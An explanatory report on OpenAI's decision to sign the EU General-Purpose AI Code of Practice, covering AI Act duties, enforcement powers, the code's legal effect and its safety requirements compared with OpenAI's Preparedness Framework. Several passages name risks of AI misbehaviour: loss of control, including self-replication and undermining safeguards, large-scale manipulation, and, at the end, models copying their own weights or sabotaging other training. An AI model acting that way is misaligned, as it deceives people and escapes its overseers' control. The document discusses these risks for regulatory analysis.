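# OpenAI's decision to sign the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

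## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and the code written to go with them

On 11 July 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it intended to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies that make AI models with a wide range of uses. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, refused to sign on 18 July. OpenAI's reasons are in dispute. It may have signed to cooperate with public institutions, to secure its place in the European market at low cost, or to strengthen its case that one government should accept compliance with another's rules, and it could have had all three motives.

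The code accompanies the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and sorts them by risk, from those it bans to those on which it places no duties. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. These rules apply to the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

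According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules cover companies from outside the EU, and offering a model as a download, as a cloud service or through an API (the interface by which other firms' software calls a model) counts as placing it on the market. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU to keep the model's technical documentation for ten years and deal with the authorities.

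### What the Act requires of providers

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* has four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- It must write technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and the results of evaluations, and hand this over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.
- It must give separate documentation to companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own duties under the Act.
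- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular it must detect and respect opt-outs, because a 2019 directive lets rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A company is exempt from the two documentation duties for any model it releases under a free and open-source licence with public weights (the numbers that training produces). The exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk.

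Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The Commission's examples, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), include help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, models that escape human control, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and damage to fundamental rights. Article 55, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds four duties for providers of models with such risk. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which deliberately tries to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union. They must track serious incidents, meaning events that lead to grave harm such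 as a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Which models carry the extra duties depends initially on how much computation was used to train them. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore carries systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip performing a thousand trillion of these operations a second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take just under twelve days.

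Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but must prove it. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can be due while the model is still in training.

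*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number of models over the threshold at about 33 in July 2025, and compares this with the drafters' expectation that the safety rules would cover 5 to 15 providers at any one time. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because one provider can have several models over the threshold. But training runs keep growing, while the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, as Article 51 allows. OpenAI's flagship models are well inside the group with systemic risk, so it has the duties of both articles however many other companies are covered.

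### Why the law called for a code, and who wrote it

These duties are short, and their key terms are vague. Article 55 does not specify how much testing reflects the "state of the art", and Article 53 does not specify how detailed a "sufficiently detailed" summary is. Soder and Prović say the vagueness was deliberate, because lawmakers feared that precise rules would be out of date before they applied. The EU usually has standards bodies work out the technical detail afterwards. For the AI Act, it gave that job to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, expected them to need up to three years, but the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply in August 2025.

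To fill the gap, Article 56 of the Act required the AI Office to facilitate a code of practice, taking international approaches into account, and to have it ready by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, and those would have bound everyone. A company that disliked the draft code therefore could not assume that blocking it would prevent common rules from being adopted.

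The AI Office organised the drafting, but thirteen independent experts led the writing over eleven months. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented in workshops and in writing.

Torchio and Goodger follow the argument through four versions of the code. Much of it was about which risks a provider would have to assess. The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second split the list into two tiers. The upper tier included nuclear risks and loss of oversight, while fundamental rights and public security were among the "additional risks for consideration". Critics objected that this made assessing serious harms such as large-scale discrimination optional. The third draft kept the lower tier under an even weaker name, made concessions to model providers on copyright, and drew protests from several sides. In the final text, the experts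 dropped the tiers and a protection for whistleblowers but kept the requirement of external assessment for the most advanced models.

The experts missed the May deadline by about ten weeks, most likely because of the fight over the third draft. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog of the law firm DLA Piper, says only that a long drafting process overran. Torchio and Goodger give more background. Rightsholders and civil society groups wanted a stricter text, while companies threatened not to sign a strict one and American officials backed them. Experts in the working groups complained that the Commission became much less open with them from around the third draft. In late May, a news outlet reported that the Commission was considering pausing the whole Act. The Commission turned out to have considered a pause only in case the technical standards ran into trouble, but for some weeks participants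 could not be sure that the law behind the code would apply on time.

The Commission published the finished code on 10 July 2025, which left providers 23 days before their duties began. OpenAI announced its decision to sign the next day.

The code has three chapters, which the Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for recording the information that Article 53 requires providers to document. The copyright chapter sets out practical measures for the copyright policy, including rules for the software that collects training material from the web. The safety and security chapter, by far the longest, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and describes how they should assess and limit that risk. Signatories can cite their adherence to the code as evidence that they comply with the Act, but adherence does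 not create a presumption of conformity.

### When the rules apply

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline for the code passes |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission confirms the code as a compliance tool |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
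| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

Article 113, whose current text appears in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, created the one-year gap between duties and enforcement. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Article 113 brings forward the chapter on general-purpose models and most of the chapter on penalties by a year. It does not bring forward Article 101, which contains the fines for providers of these models, or the AI Office's powers of investigation. So from August 2025 a provider that launched a new model had to obey the law, while the AI Office could ask questions but not compel answers. Providers of older models had two more years to comply.

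The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, left these dates for general-purpose models unchanged but postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for hiring or border control. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators wrote in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that they postponed these rules because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

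The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's role to include supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office's supervision of OpenAI would therefore cover ChatGPT as well as the models it runs on.

### What the AI Office can do

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes each step in the EU's escalating set of enforcement powers. The powers formally belong to the Commission, which must entrust the work to the AI Office.

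The Commission starts by requesting information. It can demand the documentation a provider has to keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough to settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly when the Scientific Panel has raised an alert. It may bring in independent experts, and it can require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

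As a corrective measure, the Commission can call on a provider to meet its duties under Article 53. It can also call for steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". Before making either request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments on a systemic risk during those talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

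The Commission's strongest power is to make a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum covers breaches of the Act's duties, failures to answer a request for information, refusals to give access to a model and failures to carry out a corrective measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request for information or refusing access, but Article 101 has no such tier. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the provider before it decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel,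 reduce or increase the fine.

It is hard to predict how readily the AI Office will move to stronger enforcement measures. During the first year it held technical compliance dialogues with providers. In its answer on what would change in August 2026, the Commission called these "a first tool of choice" and expected them to continue, perhaps more intensively. It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Staffing also limits what the AI Office can do. In May 2026 Christoph judged it badly short of resources and cited a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that it should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot fine anyone, already had about 250 employees in 2025, according to Torchio and Goodger.

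## What OpenAI announced and what signing means in law

Reports on OpenAI and the code often confuse four things: announcing an intention to sign, signing, adhering to the code, and complying with the AI Act. Corinne Khayat, a lawyer at the French firm UGGC Avocats, wrote that OpenAI had hinted it would "adhere" to the code, when OpenAI had announced only that it planned to sign. The Act adds to the confusion because *Article 56* lets the AI Office invite providers "to adhere" to a code, meaning to join it. Elsewhere, and below, adherence means doing what the code says. A company can sign and then fail to adhere, and it can comply with the Act without signing the code.

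| Step | What it involves | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing an intention | A public statement with no legal effect | 11 July 2025 |
| Signing | A form that commits the company to the code | Signed by the start of August 2025 |
| Adhering | Doing what the code says | Expected since signing; leniency for gaps ended on 2 August 2026 |
| Complying with the Act | Meeting the legal duties themselves | A duty since 2 August 2025 for new models, and from 2 August 2027 for older ones |

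### The condition in OpenAI's announcement

In its post of 11 July, OpenAI announced its "intention to sign" the code, "subject to the current version being formally approved by the AI Board", which consists of representatives of the member states. The Board therefore had to approve the text that the Commission had published the day before, without changes. OpenAI did not exclude any of the three chapters, give a date for signing or explain how it would carry out particular measures. Later in the post, it wrote as if it had already signed, and it gave far more space to a commercial programme for Europe than to the code.

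Strictly speaking, the Board had no power to approve a code. Under Article 56(6) as it stood in 2025, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the AI Office and the Board had to assess whether the code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result. The Commission could separately approve a code through an implementing act (a binding measure that goes through a committee of member states), giving it "general validity" throughout the EU. OpenAI almost certainly meant the assessment when it referred to approval, because it mentioned the Board's "upcoming adequacy assessment" in the same sentence.

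The law was also unclear on this point, because Article 53(4) refers to an "approved" code without specifying which procedure counts as approval. If only an implementing act counted, nobody could have relied on the code in August 2025. In its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) said that a positive adequacy assessment is enough. The legislators confirmed this a year later in the Digital Omnibus (European Union). They removed the option of an implementing act and wrote in the preamble that providers should be able to rely on a code that has passed the assessment. They also made the Commission solely responsible for the assessment, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

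The approval came on 1 August 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), three weeks after OpenAI's post and one day before the duties began. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, notes that the Commission's opinion left the Board to issue its own assessment. The Commission now states on its page about the code that both it and the Board have confirmed the code as adequate. The approved text was still the 10 July version, so OpenAI got what it had asked for.

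OpenAI lost very little by setting the condition. A code that failed the assessment would have had no value under Article 53(4), so no company would have had a legal reason to follow it. A condition also made sense because the European Commission, in its questions and answers on signing, asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, when they would not yet know the result of the assessment.

By the start of August, 26 companies had signed, including OpenAI. The Commission's public list does not give the date on which OpenAI or any other company signed. In September 2026, OpenAI was still among the 21 companies listed as signatories to the whole code.

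### Why the code gives no presumption of conformity

Article 53(4), in the European Commission's current text, gives a provider different ways to show that it meets the duties for all general-purpose models:

- It may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard is published.
- If it complies with a European harmonised standard, it gets a presumption of conformity for the duties which that standard covers.
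- If it does neither, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* has the same rule for the extra duties on models with systemic risk. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, reproduced in DATUREX's *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

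Reliance and a presumption differ in who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the Commission doubts that a company's tests of a model reflect the state of the art. If the company followed a harmonised standard on testing, the law presumes that it complied, and the Commission has to show otherwise. If the company followed the code, it can offer that as evidence, but the Commission can weigh it against everything else it knows and reach its own view.

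The Commission's guidelines state that adhering to a code does not give a presumption of conformity, unlike following harmonised standards. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the legislators also describe codes as having "limited legal effect" and add that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A preamble does not create rules of its own, but this one agrees with the wording of Article 53(4). Many summaries miss the distinction between codes and standards. For example, a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that EU regulators "will assume" that companies following the code meet the matching legal requirements, which amounts to a presumption of conformity.

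In practice, a company that carries out the whole code may still get fairly close to a presumption. The Commission has found the code adequate, so if it accused such a company of breaching Article 55, it would have to explain why that assessment did not hold for the company's model. That would be awkward but possible, because the duty to test by state-of-the-art methods changes as the methods improve, while the code's text stays the same until someone revises it. A model could also turn out to have a dangerous capability that the experts did not foresee in 2025. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the Commission also acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

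When OpenAI signed, no provider could have the stronger protection that comes from following a harmonised standard, because none existed for general-purpose models. The code was the most convenient evidence of compliance available. Once a standard covers a duty, OpenAI will no longer be entitled to rely on the code for that duty and will have to follow the standard or show another adequate means of compliance.

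### What the Commission offers signatories

The Commission offers signatories three things: supervision focused on whether they adhere to the code, credit when it sets fines, and leniency during the first year. Only the credit on fines has a basis in the Act. The other two are enforcement policy, set out in guidelines and answers that do not bind the Commission as a law would. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but it has reserved the right to amend or withdraw them.

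The European Commission's guidelines say it will focus on monitoring whether signatories follow the code. The AI Office can then check a signatory against a known list of measures. With other companies, it first has to find out what they do, and it warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. This is probably the most useful of the offers to signatories for a company like OpenAI, which releases models often and would otherwise have to explain its methods from scratch each time.

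The offer applies only to signatories that adhere to the code. Signing also leaves open other routes to an investigation. For example, a company that builds products on OpenAI's models can still lodge a reasoned complaint with the AI Office under Article 89.

Signing the code does not guarantee a lower fine. In the European Commission's text of the Act, Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments "made" in a code when it sets a fine, but leaves open whether they should raise or lower it. The Commission says in its guidelines that it "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, if the company has "implemented" them. The guidelines mention only a reduction. A company that signed the code and then ignored it could not expect a reduction under the guidelines, and the wording of Article 101 would let the Commission count the broken commitments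 against it.

The credit also doesn't change the maximum fine. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the 3% limit is €600 million whether or not it has signed. The code can affect only the size of the fine the Commission sets within that limit.

The first-year leniency has been exaggerated the most. In its questions and answers on the final code, the European Commission promised that signatories who did not carry out every commitment immediately would be considered to be acting in good faith, and that the AI Office would not treat them as having broken their commitments or "reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Commission was more guarded in its separate answers on signing, where it said the AI Office will "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments and gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that takes time.

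William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes this as a two-tier system, in which signatories are shielded for a year while companies outside the code face immediate legal risk. The Irish law firm also says the period ends on 2 August 2025, which is a year too early. The larger problem is that companies outside the code had the same year without fines, because the AI Office's enforcement powers had not yet begun. They could also get help, since the AI Office invited any provider that expected difficulties to explain how and when it would comply.

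Signatories received more favourable treatment from the AI Office, which offered to work closely with them in particular so that their models could reach the EU market without delay. This had some commercial value but did not give them immunity. A company that had trained, or was training, a model with systemic risk for release after 2 August 2025 still had to notify the Commission within two weeks of that date. The leniency ended in August 2026, and OpenAI can no longer cite its good faith as a signatory to excuse an unfinished measure.

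### Broken commitments, partial signatures and withdrawal

A signatory that breaks a commitment does not automatically break the law. The Commission says the code imposes no obligations, and the American law firm Paul, Weiss reads it the same way in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act, and the code is not part of the Act. But a company that departs from the code on some point can no longer use it as evidence there, and has to show that it met the legal duty in another way.

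The code calls for external assessment of the most advanced models, but Article 55 does not mention it. A signatory that tests a new model thoroughly but only in-house, when the code requires outside assessors, has broken its commitment. Whether it has also broken the law depends on whether its own tests were good enough to count as state of the art. A signatory that conceals a serious incident breaches both the code and Article 55, since both require it to report the incident, and the Commission can fine it for breaching the Act.

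A company may also keep every commitment in the code and still break the law. The code's three chapters do not cover the public summary of training content, so a signatory that never published one would breach Article 53 however well it followed the code. Following the code also does not satisfy the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, because a company can use the code only to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53(1) and 55(1), which do not contain that duty.

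In practice, the Commission lets companies sign only part of the code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission accepted this but said that xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The legal basis for this is weak. Article 56(7) expressly allows a provider without systemic risk to limit itself to the duties in Article 53, which cover transparency and copyright, but those are the duties xAI left out. A court could in theory object, but it is hard to see who would bring the case, because xAI benefits from the arrangement and the Commission loses nothing, since the duties xAI left out still apply.

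The European Commission says in its answers on signing that a signatory may withdraw at any time, and it mentions no notice period or penalty. If OpenAI withdrew, it would lose the favourable treatment but keep all its legal duties, and it would have to justify its methods like any company outside the code. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should come by mid-2027. If the text changes, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new version, so OpenAI's 2025 signature does not carry over to later versions.

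A company that doesn't sign the code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act. The Commission suggests, for example, a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with those in the code. This makes the code a reference point even for companies that rejected it, so William Fry's description of it as close to a baseline for proving compliance is fair on this point. But a difference from the code is not a breach, and a company may argue that its own method works as well or better.

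A company could also follow the whole code without signing it. Article 53(4) requires a provider to "adhere" and does not mention a signature, but the Commission describes the simpler procedure as one for companies that sign and then adhere. A company that has not signed could submit a gap analysis showing no gaps, which ought to be strong evidence. It might still get more questions than a signatory, because the AI Office would learn about its measures later and would have no prior commitment to check them against.

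### The same request to three companies

Suppose that in late 2026 the AI Office sends an identical formal request to OpenAI, xAI and Meta, each of which has just released a model with systemic risk. It asks each company for the model's technical documentation, including how the company trained the model and how much computing power and energy the training used. It also asks how the company assessed the model's systemic risks. This scenario is hypothetical but uses the three companies' actual positions on the Code.

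| | OpenAI: whole code | xAI: safety and security chapter only | Meta: not a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | Can send the code's standard Model Documentation Form | Sends its own documents and explains why they are adequate | Sends its own documents and explains why they are adequate |
| Assessment of systemic risks | Shows that it followed the code | Shows that it followed the code | Explains its own method, perhaps with a gap analysis |
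| Likely focus of further questions | Whether it did what the code says | The code for risk, its own methods for documentation | Whether its methods satisfy the Act at all |

All three companies have the same legal duty to hand over the documents and the same protection for trade secrets. OpenAI has an advantage because the AI Office already knows what a complete answer from OpenAI should look like. xAI has that advantage for only half of the request. Meta may have equally good documents, but it must also persuade the AI Office of their quality.

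If all three negligently left the figure for energy use out of their answers to a formal request, the answers would be incomplete, and the Commission could fine each company up to the same share of turnover. OpenAI could ask for credit for the commitments it had carried out. xAI could do so only for the chapter it signed, which has little to do with energy use, and Meta could not do so at all. OpenAI's argument would be weakened, however, because the missing figure is part of the documentation it had promised to keep.

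## What the code requires and how much of it was new to OpenAI

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that signing "reinforces" safety and transparency measures it had "pioneered" over several years. By July 2025, it had several such measures in place. Its Preparedness Framework set out how it tested models for severe risks and when it would hold a model back. With each major release, it published a system card describing what the model could do and how OpenAI had tested it. Its Model Spec described how its models should behave, and outside experts in its Red Teaming Network tried to make them misbehave.

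The rest of this section follows a hypothetical flagship model, Heron, from training to release. Heron's developer has signed the whole code. On 2 March it notifies the Commission that Heron will cross the computation threshold for systemic risk, and it plans to release the model in the EU on 1 September. Where a duty comes from the AI Act itself, the code only describes how to meet it.

### Training records and copyright

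The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires the company to record everything on the Model Documentation Form by the release date, though it may use its own format. The form covers the model's architecture and size, the main stages of training, where the training data came from and how the company screened out illegal material. It also covers the computation used in training and the energy consumed, in megawatt-hours. Some of these figures are hard to reconstruct afterwards, so the company has to start collecting them when training starts.

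The precision of the figures depends on who receives them. The AI Office can get Heron's parameter count (its number of weights) and its training computation to two significant figures. National authorities get a size band, the highest being "more than a trillion", and the computation to the nearest order of magnitude. Companies that build products on Heron get the size band but not the computation. They receive their part of the form without asking, and if they request further information that they need, Heron's developer normally has 14 days to provide it. The AI Office has to request information, and can request only what is strictly necessary. The developer keeps old versions of the documentation for ten years after Heron's release.

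OpenAI's system cards covered its models' capabilities and testing. None of the practices it listed in its announcement involved disclosing a model's size, computation or energy use. OpenAI presumably already had most of these figures, so the new requirement was to keep them in a fixed form for a regulator.

The copyright chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires OpenAI to have a single written copyright policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out. When the company's crawlers collect text for Heron from the web, they may not bypass paywalls and must skip websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers. They must also obey robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers should not access on a website, and other machine-readable opt-outs that standards bodies have adopted or rightsholders widely use.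 In December 2025, the European Commission was still consulting on which other opt-outs count, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

The chapter also covers the model's outputs. The company must take proportionate technical steps to stop Heron from unlawfully reproducing protected training material, forbid infringing uses in its terms, and give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain. These measures do not settle whether the training was lawful. Copyright law applies in full to signatories, including when they use material that others scraped.

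OpenAI's announcement does not mention any copyright measures, such as a single copyright policy or a complaints procedure. Obeying robots.txt was not new, because OpenAI had let websites use it to block its GPTBot crawler since 2023.

### The safety framework

The safety and security chapter (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) starts with a written framework for managing systemic risk. Heron's developer must approve its framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which means by 30 March, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

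The company must explain in its framework when during training it will run lighter tests, which risk levels it distinguishes, and what safeguards each level requires. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level that any of them has reached so far. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), in which the lighter tests take place each time effective computation doubles, among other occasions. In the sample, a model reaches one of the risk levels for cyberattacks when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR says the code does not prescribe these levels, and METR does not consider its sample state of the art.

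Much of this already existed in the 15 April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each risk it tracks, OpenAI defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. OpenAI also committed to reviewing the document at least once a year and published a list of changes. It did not estimate when its models would reach the next level.

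The code also requires a yearly check on whether the company has followed its own framework, covering every lapse and the reason for it. OpenAI's document is weaker because it provides only for investigating lapses that employees report or that otherwise come to light. The difference matters because company frameworks are hard to check from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to tell whether companies had kept them. The code only partly fixes this because it is vague in places too, relying heavily on the word "appropriate". OpenAI did not publish a document matching its practices to the code until its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

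### Which risks count, and when they are acceptable

Before release, the company fully assesses Heron. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which are systemic. Whatever it lists, it must also assess four named risks. For each one, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

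OpenAI's framework sorted risks differently. OpenAI measured every major new model against set thresholds for risks in a "Tracked Category". For those in a "Research Category", it studied the threat and worked on tests, but had no thresholds.

| Risk named in the code | What it covers | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier or more damaging | Tracked biological and chemical risks; nuclear and radiological in research only |
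| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Tracked AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards in research only |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Tracked |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | In neither group |

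OpenAI said it moved nuclear risks to research because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It planned to consult the US government. The code's drafters foresaw this difficulty and listed stand-ins for classified material among their examples of suitable tests, but they still included the risk.

For each of the four named risks, the company must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that Heron has not reached. It must also add a safety margin in case its tests understated Heron's abilities or its safeguards fail. If it does not find the risks acceptable, it must not continue developing, releasing or using Heron until it has reduced them.

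The code's weakness is that it lets each company set its own risk levels and decide what is acceptable, with no maximum. A lenient company could therefore follow every step of the procedure and still release a dangerous model, as long as its reasoning withstood the AI Office's scrutiny. OpenAI's own rule had the same weakness, because it required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks and OpenAI's leadership decided what was sufficient.

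OpenAI's framework contains an exception that the code lacks. If a competitor releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It may do so only if it concludes that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, says so publicly, and remains more protective than the competitor. Under the code, OpenAI could argue that its model adds little risk when a similar one is already available, but it would still have to justify why the risk from its own model is acceptable.

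### Harmful manipulation

The code and OpenAI's practice differed most clearly on harmful manipulation, which the code defines as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The drafters were especially worried about long conversations and people who cannot tell they are being influenced.

OpenAI used to track a very similar risk, persuasion. Its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion, each on a scale from "low" to "critical". OpenAI removed persuasion on 15 April 2025, less than three months before the Commission published the code. By then its recent models had reached "medium" on the persuasion scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

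OpenAI gave two reasons. First, it considered many of the problems societal, to be dealt with by measures such as labelling AI-generated content, for which it was supporting state laws. Second, it said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

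The second reason is sound under OpenAI's own definition. Suppose a government used a model to talk a few hundred thousand voters out of voting, in private conversations, and this changed the result of a national election. OpenAI's definition would most likely exclude the case, because nobody would have died and the economic damage would be impossible to calculate. The code would include it on the same facts, because it counts damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as harm in its own right.

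OpenAI's substitutes are harder to defend as an equivalent. A ban on political campaigning restricts how customers may use a model, and investigations find some of those who break it. Neither measures how persuasive the model is, so OpenAI would not learn from them that a new model was much better at changing people's minds than the last one. OpenAI said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, but that work no longer had a threshold that could delay a release.

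Outside reactions were mixed, though critics focused on this change. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be shifting from treating persuasion as a core risk to either treating it as a broader social and regulatory question or covering it under its existing rules. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a Research Category.

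In OpenAI's defence, it was now doing what most of the industry did. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that company frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, though some developers also consider other risks. Manipulation is also hard to measure. A test can show clearly whether a model can find a software flaw, but a change in someone's opinion after a conversation may not last, and an effect found in a paid experiment may not occur in an election.

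Once OpenAI signed, it no longer had this choice. The code lets a company use criteria other than capability levels for risks the company identifies itself, if capability levels are unsuitable. It does not allow this for the four risks it names, which include harmful manipulation, so a signatory has to define measurable levels of manipulative capability. Heron's developer might, for example, compare how much Heron and trained human persuaders shift people's views in conversation, and set its next level at the point where Heron shifts them more. It would then also need outside evaluators for this risk, and could not release Heron if the result was unacceptable.

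### Outside evaluators

By default, the code requires independent evaluators to test Heron for each systemic risk. OpenAI must give them enough access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The evaluators must be independent of OpenAI in their finances, operations and management. Whether a member of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network would qualify depends on that person's ties to the company.

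The company can go without outsiders in two cases. The first is when it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which requires benchmark scores no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially add to the risk. A flagship like Heron would rarely qualify, but a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model often could.

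The code gives 20 business days as an example of how long a proper search might take and describes at least 20 more as appropriate for most tests. If the company finishes the search before starting the tests, it needs at least eight weeks and has to begin by early July to release Heron on 1 September. This may be one of the code's more noticeable burdens for a company that releases models as often as OpenAI does.

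OpenAI was already ahead of many competitors in this area. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked it second among the companies assessed, and credited it with testing models before adding safeguards and with sharing more detail on outside evaluations. But in its own framework, OpenAI promised third-party testing only if it decided that a release warranted it and "when available and feasible". The code instead requires signatories to justify not using outside testers.

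After release, the company must still give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to Heron, including its least restricted version, and publish its criteria for choosing them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who stay within certain limits, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's framework had no comparable guarantee.

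### Security of the model weights

A thief who copies Heron's weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. The company therefore has to state which attackers it is protecting the weights against. At a minimum, these include insiders and a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months to work and up to €1 million to spend. The code counts AI models as insiders because a model could try to copy itself outside the company's systems or sabotage the training of another model.

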